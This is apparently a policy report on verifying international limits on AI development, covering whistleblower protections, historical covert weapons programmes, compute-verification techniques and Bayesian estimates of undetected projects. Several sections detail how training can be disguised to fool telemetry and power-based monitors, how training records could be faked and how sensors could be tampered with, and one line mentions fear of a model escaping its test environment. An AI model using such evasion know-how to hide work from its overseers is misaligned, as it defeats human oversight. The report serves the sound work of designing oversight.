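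Without such access, foreign monitors lose most of the methods that work on small sites. Utilities won't give them electricity records, and their aircraft can't enter the country's airspace without permission. They can still use satellites, which might show a new building, a power line or an unusual amount of cooling. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to miss a well-hidden site of 10,000 chips. Even if an image revealed a suspicious building, outsiders would need other evidence of what was inside, perhaps from somebody who had worked there.

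## Learning from insiders, hiring, money and published research

A satellite can show that a building has a lot of cooling equipment, but employees know what the computers are for, and may also know that the company skipped its safety tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check one another's large AI projects. Three of them depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying. Governments could start using these now, while the other three rely on devices, in or around the chips, that still need a lot of research. Nobody knows how well the human methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are.

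### What employees may report

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a breach of the law, but a lot of careless AI work is legal. An engineer who thinks a model will escape from its test environment may not be able to name any law the company is breaking. Laws in California and the EU, and a bill in the US Senate, deal with this differently.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | People protected | What they may report | To whom |
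|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Mainly employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents | Breaches of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Applies to the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the AI Office and sometimes the public |
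| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Still a bill | Present and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around an advanced model | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

California's protection is the narrowest. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, refers to "covered employees". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that these are employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and that it is unclear exactly who qualifies. Other employees are protected only when they report a breach of the law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill, according to the California State Assembly, although outside firms do some of the most sensitive testing.

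Large developers in California must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously within the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company has to update the whistleblower every month on its investigation. It also has to tell its officers and directors about such reports at least every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report.

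The EU protects more people and is the only one of the three that protects some disclosures to the public, for instance when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. The AI Office has accepted anonymous reports online since November 2025. To be protected, an employee still has to report a breach of EU law, but the AI Act's safety duties are broad enough that reckless work could well be a breach. The Act exempts military and national security uses, which include most of what a secret government laboratory would do.

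The American bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would suit AI safety best because it covers dangers whether or not they are illegal. An employee who lost a job for reporting such a danger could get the job back, with double the lost pay, plus legal costs. A company could not use a contract to take these rights away. Senate records show that senators introduced the bill in May 2025 and sent it to committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that two of the bill's sponsors offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, was still campaigning for the bill in mid-October, and neither version had become law by early December.

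New York has acted without waiting for Congress. In September its attorney general asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal practices through a website that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

### Warnings from inside the companies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues report that his refusal put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk, and that OpenAI backed down after journalists covered the dispute. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

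More recently, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years and warned that people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. A warning like this is good evidence of what some staff fear, but to act on it a regulator would need details it could check, such as which model failed which test. An employee who posted those details online might break a confidentiality agreement, and neither California's law nor the Senate bill would protect the post.

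Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. The Senate bill would help in such cases by borrowing a procedure from aviation law. Once an employee showed that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

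### When the employer is a government

An employee who reports a covert state programme risks prison or worse, and employment law offers little protection. Even the Senate bill protects only a "lawful act", and giving secrets to a foreign inspector is a crime almost everywhere. Scher therefore suggests anonymous channels, large rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

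That model would have to change for AI. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so an informant's share would be between $100,000 and $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo risked. A foreign government running a secret programme would pay no fine at all, so whoever wanted the information would have to fund the reward.

Anonymity also protects informants less than it seems to. If only thirty people know about a training run, a convincing description of it must have come from one of them. Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, adds in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI makes informants easier to catch, because a security service can use it to search huge quantities of camera footage for suspicious meetings. He also expects more false reports. AI can invent a plausible career, produce matching documents and keep the story consistent for years, and a large reward would give people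 a reason to try this. But he thinks many people who work on AI have mixed feelings about it. Some may care little about which country wins but be willing to talk if they think the work endangers everyone.

Inspectors could also ask to interview researchers, a right that the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them at chemical sites. Scher suggests that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent mistreatment. This would protect an innocent researcher, but one who worked on a covert programme would be unlikely to describe it in front of an official from the government that ran it. In November 2002 the UN Security Council tried to avoid this problem in Iraq by letting inspectors interview scientists without Iraqi officials present, and take the scientists and their families abroad. But the first scientists the inspectors approached insisted on having an official there.

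Lie detectors would not solve the problem. Mulligan cites an AI model that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory. Suppose inspectors used it on 10,000 researchers, 100 of whom worked on a covert project and lied about it. If the model was equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers, it would catch 98 of the 100 but also flag 198 innocent people. At 80% accuracy, which may be more realistic outside a laboratory, it would flag 80 guilty people and 1,980 innocent ones. The results might help inspectors decide whom to question again, but they would be poor grounds for an accusation.

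### Two secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The treaty, which came into force in 1975, banned biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. Around the same time, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines and secretly developed weapons. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation believable.

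The programme stayed secret until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. His account showed that the programme was far larger than Western governments had thought. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive, and the Soviet government continued to deny everything. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Later that year Biopreparat's former deputy head, Ken Alibek, moved to the United States and described it in more detail.

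Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz came to light much sooner. On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington about secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Natanz in February 2003 and found centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran argued that it had not yet been required to declare the plant because it had not brought any nuclear material there. But the inspectors later found undeclared work with uranium elsewhere, partly by collecting microscopic particles from surfaces and equipment.

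The group's source remains unclear, and Western intelligence agencies may already have known about the site. The group also wanted to bring down the Iranian government, and independent analysts found little to support a similar announcement it made in 2015. But the inspectors could act on the tip without trusting the group, because the tip gave them a place to visit. A tip could be just as useful in finding an undeclared data centre, because inspectors with an address would need to visit one building instead of thousands chosen at random.

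Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, suggests that governments shouldn't count on an insider to reveal a secret project. It employed tens of thousands of people at its height, but even if it averaged only 10,000 over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, that is one defector per 150,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 200 staff would have one defector every 750 years. The rate would probably be higher for AI, since most of Biopreparat's staff knew only part of the secret and few could travel abroad. AI researchers move between countries and employers more freely, and some have already given up money to speak. But a state could keep the staff of a secret project at home, and as AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will need to know about it.

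An AI project also leaves inspectors less to find. Anthrax killed people in Sverdlovsk and uranium left particles in Iran, but a deleted model may leave nothing comparable in the building. An informant could bring out code or records of a training run as proof. The weights would be stronger proof, but bringing them out would also spread the dangerous model. No treaty yet bans secret AI development, as one banned the Soviet programme, so an informant today would have no international inspectors to call.

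### Hiring, payments and silence

Without an informant, investigators can look for the people and purchases a project needs. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies use financial records to detect hiring and chip rentals, and concentrate on people and organisations likely to do forbidden research. There are few enough specialists to make this possible. If several experts in training large models left their jobs in the same few months and moved to the same city, it would be worth finding out who employed them.

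One researcher leaving without announcing a new job is very weak evidence of a covert project. They may have joined a start-up that hasn't launched yet, gone into finance, had a child or stopped posting online. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but even a low rate would make a small project hard to detect. If 1% of 20,000 researchers disappeared from public view each year for innocent reasons, that would be 200 people. A covert project that recruited 20 more would account for one in eleven of the disappearances.

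Payments are more revealing for large projects, since many universities and small companies could buy sixteen chips without raising suspicion. At the draft treaty's price of about $31,000 a chip, 20,000 H100s would cost about $625 million, and a bank or cloud company would notice an unknown customer spending that much. But 20,000 is about a thousandth of the world's stock of AI chips, so most orders of this size come from ordinary businesses. A state could also hide the money in a military budget or take chips from a company it controls.

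It can also be informative when researchers stop publishing. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded, correctly, that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it. His reasoning worked because physicists normally published such results. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons, so when their researchers stop publishing, the reason is usually company policy. It would be more suspicious if a university group suddenly stopped publishing on a productive subject, although its members might have run out of money or taken jobs in industry.

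If a treaty restricted AI research, investigators could infer even less from silence, because researchers who obeyed would stop publishing too. Publications would mainly expose people who broke the rules openly. Scher thinks some would publish anyway for ideological reasons, and points out that the IAEA already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

### Verifying a ban on research

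Scher's suggestions come from a June 2026 paper on how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable. He works at MIRI, which wants such a ban. He deliberately does not define exactly what the ban would cover. The paper lists 28 measures, some of which would do more to prevent violations than to detect them.

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
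| Watching known organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, signed statements from staff |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods |
| Stopping the spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Protecting weights, algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and spying to work best against covert projects, and automated checks in known organisations. An AI system could read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. But the inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the system. A cheaper option is to require at least five employees from different divisions to sign a statement that the company is doing no forbidden research. Scher admits that this would not stop a highly competent violator, but it would give each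 signatory a personal reason to ask questions.

Resident auditors have a good precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Researchers are harder to monitor than reactors, however, because they can think about a forbidden idea at home and test it on somebody else's computer. Many useful experiments need only a few chips, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every collection that small. Allowed and forbidden experiments can also look the same from outside. Finding 20,000 undeclared chips is enough to establish a violation, but an inspector who finds a new training method still has to work out what it is for.

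A ban might work reasonably well even if inspectors missed a lot, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce work on advanced AI to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. If 20,000 people did this work before, the remaining effort would equal that of 200 to 2,000 people, which is still enough for several serious projects. AI systems able to do the research could also replace many of the people who had stopped.

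Monitoring software on researchers' computers, undercover agents and compulsory interviews could help a government silence its critics, as Scher acknowledges. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might have to approve searches. Governments may also hesitate to use powers they already have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no country has ever done so.

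## Checking what declared computers are used for

An inspector who counts the chips in a declared data centre still can't tell what they are computing. Training a model to attack hospitals takes the same hardware and electricity as training one to help programmers, and the owner won't let a rival's inspectors read its code, data or weights. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into confirming that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, and confirming that the chips did nothing else.

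### Traces of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do both. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, each chip would pause and copy whatever part of a model's weights was in its memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would save a hash of it, a short code calculated from the data. Changing a single weight would change the hash, but nobody could work out the weights from the hash.

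The developer would also keep a record of every training run, containing the data in the order it was used, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the developer would give inspectors only hashes of this record. The hashes would commit the developer to that record without revealing its contents.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the saved hashes. For each hash, the developer would have to show which training run the weights came from. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would rerun only samples. They would take two consecutive copies of the weights, train the earlier one on the data listed as used between them, and check that the result was close to the later one. It would rarely be identical, because small hardware differences add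 up. The reruns would take place on a small cluster of computers that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. Inspectors could learn how much compute the run used, whether its data included attack code and how the finished model scored on agreed tests, without seeing the model.

Inspectors need to check fewer chips to catch a larger run, because it leaves traces on more of them. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s. By Shavit's figures, inspectors who checked about 770 of its chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. If the limit were 13 times as high, they would need to check only 60 a year. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the whole world for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. That estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as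 fast as an H100, which is somewhat more computing power than Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025.

The weak point is the developer's training record. A developer that had trained a forbidden model might invent a harmless training history that led to the same weights, and Shavit admits that nobody has a provably secure way to tell a genuine record from a good fake. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods of this kind. However, the developer would have to commit to its record before learning how inspectors would test it, and Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

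### Why a small sample is enough

Suppose a developer's records cover 30,000 segments of training, 300 of them false, and inspectors rerun 1% of the segments at random. Each false segment has a 99% chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. They would have the same chance if the 300 were hidden among 30 million segments, provided they still reran 1%.

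With only 30 false segments, the chance of catching at least one falls to 26%, and inspectors would have to rerun about 9.5% of the records to restore it to 95%. The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false segment they rerun. If they miss half of them, the chance with the original 300 false segments falls from 95% to 78%.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya starts from a fixed number of checks instead. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, however many records there are. A large company therefore needs no more checks than a small one, but 1% of its computing is a much larger amount. Limiting the amount of hidden work, rather than the share, would require more checks as the company grew.

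Rerunning samples can't reveal a training run that the developer left out of its records. Under Shavit's proposal, traces saved on the chips would reveal it, but chips don't yet save them in a form an inspector could trust. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of training that existing hardware gives off.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Nvidia's chips continuously report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other physical readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from nine of these readings, taken once a second. The tests covered nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with at most eight chips in one machine, and included about 1,400 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.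 The program correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second samples.

They then tried to defeat the classifier over five rounds. In each round, they invented new ways to disguise training and then added the examples to the classifier's training data, ending with 20 families of disguise. Before the classifier was trained on any of them, it missed one family every time. Once it was trained on examples of a family, it caught every disguise in that family.

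An inspector would have to worry more about disguises nobody had seen before. To measure how well the classifier detects these, Rahman and Tajdari trained it with one family of disguises left out at a time, then tested it on that family.

| Disguises the classifier had not seen | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average of 18 families designed without knowledge of the classifier | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families, including two designed with that knowledge | 92.2% |
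| Four families that used several chips | 99.6% to 100% |
| Weakest family designed without that knowledge | 59.1% |
| Weakest family designed with it | 42.6% |

The averages count every family equally, but a cheat who could test several disguises would choose the one that worked best, so 42.6% or 59.1% is the more realistic figure for such a cheat. The result for several chips is more encouraging, because nobody trains a leading model on one chip. However, none of those four families was designed with knowledge of the classifier, and eight chips are far fewer than the thousands in a real training run.

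The classifier also misclassified about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips running only inference would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment, so an inspector would need to combine many samples before accusing anyone. The classifier also cannot distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one, so it would be useful mainly at sites whose owners have promised to do no training at all.

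Above all, the results depend on the readings being genuine. A chip's owner controls the software that reports them and could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that a working system would need protected readings, a secure channel to the inspector and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software.

### Measuring power from outside

An inspector who doesn't trust a chip's own readings can clamp a sensor around its power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, using one Nvidia H200 and 17 open-weight models. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. It detected three of four unfamiliar methods of disguising training at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88% of the time, depending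 on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote it after seeing that disguise succeed, so the result is weaker evidence that the rule would catch a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

It may be easier to learn what permitted work looks like than to anticipate every way of disguising forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 doing its declared work, then flagged anything that differed. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The test also used a tiny model with 168 million weights.

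The method depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If they are incomplete, the monitor may raise constant alarms, so the inspector at least knows that something is wrong. But in one test with incomplete recordings, it missed all 188 episodes without raising any alarm, and an owner who interfered with the recordings could cause the same failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training for it to detect. Kimpson found that this exposes some, but not all, of the silent failures.

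Putting a sensor on every chip would take a lot of work, so inspectors might prefer one power meter for a whole building. The meter could pick up the pulse that Parshall looked for in the electricity grid, a rise and fall in power use that occurs about once a second in large training runs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this pulse even when its speed drifts. The detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings, but only 13% of disguised runs escaped a full day of monitoring. In a small experiment, that disguise also required 93% more compute to train an equally good model.

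A cheat who needed nearly twice as many chips to disguise training would have a strong reason to give up. But the power data came from a simulation, and the estimate of the extra chips needed came from a model with 30 million weights. The detector also responds to any work with a similar rhythm in its power use, including training that the rules allow.

Power measurements are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with the type of arithmetic and other choices the owner controls. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, an inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. It fell to 5.9%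 with every extra check the paper considered, including rerunning the declared work. At a site with 10,000 chips, 5.9% would equal the full theoretical output of 590 chips. If those were H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic, they could do nearly as much computing in a year as it took to train GPT-4.

### Keeping a record of the traffic

A hidden model is of little use to its owner unless data leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a kind of network tap, which copies traffic as it passes, on every cable between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world.

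The tap would calculate a hash of each batch of traffic and send only the hash to the inspector. The owner would store the traffic. Months later, the inspector could choose some hashes at random and demand the matching traffic, which would go to a secure facility for checking. An owner that had deleted or altered the traffic could not produce data that matched the hash. Inspectors could also recheck old traffic with better software, so a cheat would have to pass tests that did not exist when the traffic was recorded.

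Each side would worry that the other might use the tap to smuggle information. The owner could hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in parts of it that normally carry arbitrary numbers, so the device would even out the timing and replace those numbers with random ones that both sides helped generate. An inspector's device might send secrets out along with the hashes, so a simple glass splitter would give the owner an identical copy of everything the inspector received, and the owner could check it by recalculating every hash.

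The tap is meant to make it hard to get a forbidden model, or anything it produced, out of the building through the cables. It would not stop anyone from training such a model inside, and a company could still use one there for its own research. But any answers the model sent out by cable would have to pass the tap, and a rerun should show that the declared model had not written them. Guards would also have to stop people from carrying disks out.

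### A facility that neither side has to trust completely

Shavit's proposal requires a cluster of computers that both sides trust, but rival governments might never agree on one. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip during manufacture in a way that was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The proposed solution is to use at least three small clusters from different suppliers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. They would be inside the data centre, cut off from other networks, and each would rerun the same sample. They would release a result only if they all agreed, and it could be as brief as a pass or a list of suspicious hashes.

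Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea, building devices that measure the radiation from a warhead and show only whether it matches what the owner declared. Those devices do one simple calculation, whereas this facility would have to run large AI models.

The clusters also have to get identical answers, which is difficult because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide the work. Cankaya argues that another machine can reproduce the original answer exactly if the owner records the type of chip, the software, how the work was divided and how many requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya has shown this with a model with four billion weights, hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

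Cryptography might eventually replace the facility. In a zero-knowledge proof, the owner proves that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. Such proofs already work for a model with 13 billion weights, but proving that the model processed one text of about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes an A100 chip more than 13 minutes. Even so, Cankaya calculates that an owner with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.028% of a day's requests broke the rules. With 17 billion requests a day, nearly five million could still break the rules.

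### What exists now

Many of the parts are ordinary commercial products, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system that could withstand a determined state.

| Part | State of development | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip traces and training records (Shavit) | Design | Suitable chip software and a secure way to recognise fake records |
| Classifier using chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Prototype tested on up to eight chips | Readings the owner cannot falsify, and tests on large clusters |
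| Sensor on a chip's power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) | Prototypes tested on single chips | Tests on other chips, and far fewer false alarms |
| Power meter for a building (Kimpson and colleagues) | Tested in simulation | Measurements from a real data centre |
| Network taps (Cankaya and colleagues) | Ordinary taps are on sale; the version for rival states is a design | A working device and attempts to break it |
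| Joint rerun facility (Cankaya) | Design, with some parts tested separately | A complete facility, and exact reruns of large models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working software for fairly small models | Much greater speed |

Ordinary network taps have a good record. The company that runs Frankfurt's stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy, time-stamp and store trading traffic, partly so that regulators can check it later. Unlike the exchange, the owners of declared computers may have to assume that the inspectors checking their traffic work for a hostile spy agency.

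Published estimates of when these checks might be ready are hard to compare because they cover different things. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration tap in a few months. Cankaya's working draft gives weeks or months for installing a full system, but as a design requirement, not a forecast. The broadest estimate is in *Verification for International AI Governance*, where Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify rules about computing in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect states to be able to get around the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

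The experiments of 2026 have answered some of the scientific questions, at least on small machines, but have done much less to solve the engineering problems, which include securing thousands of sensors and taps against their owners. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a model that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 80 in five years. Harack and colleagues allow for rapid progress in algorithms, and assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites, so inspectors would have to check small data centres as well as large ones.

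### Secrecy, cost and tampering

Developers will object that inspection equipment could be used to steal their secrets. The answer is fairly convincing for network taps, because the inspector receives only hashes and the owner can check every one. The answer is less convincing for sensors on power cables. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's design and even its weights, so a sensor that can recognise training might also be good for spying. Readings taken once a second reveal much less, but they come through the owner's software, so the inspector has less reason to trust them.

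The rerun facility is even riskier, because the inspector's own computers would handle the owner's weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. A computer rigged to leak data could transmit one bit by either failing or running normally, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. Rerunning 1% of the work adds roughly 1% to a developer's computing, and reading a chip's built-in sensors costs almost nothing. Storage is more of a burden, because the owner has to keep many full copies of a model's weights, and each may take up terabytes. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are only targets, because nobody has built such a system, and they don't include the cost of inspectors to investigate the alarms.

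Tampering is the hardest problem. According to Shavit, hardware experts generally accept that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its built-in security. Inspectors can look for physical damage afterwards and check separate methods against one another, and guards and cameras can watch the equipment. A cheat who wants to stay hidden also has to succeed every time, because a single failure could expose the tampering. The risk of being caught should deter most companies, but it is a weaker deterrent to a state, which could practise on copies of the equipment until it found a reliable method.

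A mismatched hash or a disagreement between two computers may result from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip, and a guilty owner will blame the chip. Inspectors can't treat every mismatch as a violation, because false alarms would soon wreck the agreement, but nobody would fear getting caught if they accepted every excuse. Cankaya proposes measuring how often systems fail when nobody is cheating and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations, but leaves the details to the governments that would have to accept them.

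## Estimating how large a secret project could be missed

Every method of finding secret projects misses some real ones and raises some false alarms. A steady electricity load may come from a cold-storage warehouse, and a researcher who disappears from public view may have gone into finance. A monitor therefore has to work out how much each piece of evidence should change its estimate of the probability that a project exists, which it can do with Bayes' rule.

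### How much a warning tells a monitor

Suppose a monitor thinks a country has a 10% chance of running a covert project. The monitoring has an 80% chance of flagging a project if there is one, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if there isn't. Among 1,000 such countries, 100 would have a project, and the monitor would flag 80 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 900 countries without one. So 80 of the 125 flagged countries would have a project, which means a flag raises the chance from 10% to 64%. Of the 875 countries not flagged, 20 would have a project, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance to about 2%.

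The result depends heavily on the starting estimate, which statisticians call the prior.

| Chance of a project before monitoring | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 30% | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 94% | 17% |

After a flag, an official who began with a 1% estimate that the country had a secret project would still think it was probably innocent, while a colleague who began at 50% would be almost certain of its guilt, and both would have reasoned correctly. This starting estimate, or prior, has to come from judgements about a government's motives and its behaviour under other treaties, because nobody has a list of past covert AI projects from which to calculate it. The 80% and 5% are also invented, because researchers have measured error rates for some individual methods, mostly in small tests, but not for a whole monitoring system.

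The detection rate will also vary with the size of the project. Suppose the 10% prior is split evenly between a project with 10,000 chips, which the monitor would flag 65% of the time, and one with a million, which it would flag 95% of the time. The average detection rate is still 80%. If there is no flag, the chance of the small project falls from 5% to 2% and the chance of the large one falls from 5% to 0.3%, so finding nothing is much stronger evidence against a large project than against a small one.

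The monitor also has to detect a project in time. If its 80% chance of detection over two years comes from an equal chance each month, it has only a 29% chance of detecting the project in the first five months. By then, the hypothetical government laboratory with 20,000 H100s would have finished training its model.

### Signals that share a weakness

If two methods each have these error rates and their errors are independent, the monitor can multiply the rates. Then 4% of real projects would escape both methods (0.2 × 0.2), and both would wrongly flag 0.25% of innocent countries (0.05 × 0.05). If the monitor starts with a 10% prior, flags from both methods raise the probability of a project to 97%, and the absence of any flag lowers it to 0.5%.

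Suppose that 15% of covert projects are on military bases that neither method can observe. Each method still catches 80% of all projects, because it does better elsewhere, but together they miss a little over 15% instead of 4%. If neither raises a flag, the chance that a project exists is 1.8%, only slightly lower than the 2.3% when one method is used alone and raises no flag.

False alarms can also have a common cause. Suppose the two methods are press investigations and intelligence reports, and four-fifths of the false alarms in each come from rumours that reach both. About 4% of innocent countries will then get false flags from both methods, and two flags will imply a 64% chance of a project, no more than one flag did.

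Satellites, aircraft and thermal cameras all depend largely on seeing cooling equipment, so all three may miss a site that hides its cooling. Chip records and informants fail for other reasons, so adding them to a satellite search would help more than adding a second camera. But a government hiding its own project can undermine several sources of evidence at once, because it may control the customs records, the electricity company and the police.

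Adding methods also adds false alarms. If a monitor had five independent methods like these and acted on any flag, it would catch nearly every project, but it would also suspect 23% of innocent countries, and only a third of the countries it suspected would have a project. If it waited until two methods flagged the same country, it would still catch 99% of projects, and 83% of the countries it suspected would have one. These figures would be much worse if the methods shared a weakness.

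### Published estimates of what could be hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their rough upper limit is the million or so chips they expect to remain unexplained. But a hidden cluster could be larger, because a company may keep chips at an undisclosed site even if the purchase is known, and a government could order its companies to hand chips over.

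*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, tries to estimate how much a determined state could hide. It describes Plan A, the agreement that the group recommends between the United States and China. The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He reports the group's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

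The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The United States could still have ambiguous evidence, such as a flag that raises the probability of a covert project to 64%. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins, and that both China's effort and America's enforcement are competent.

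Several other figures for the same plan seem to conflict with this range, mainly because they measure different things. The table compares them using the scenario's assumption that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as at the end of 2025.

| What the figure measures | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| What China could divert, 80% range | 0.1% to 1.4% | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
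| Median for a secret project, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| The covert project in one branch of the story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Chips that investigators would fail to find, according to Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Useful compute outside large data centres | About 1% | About 2 million |

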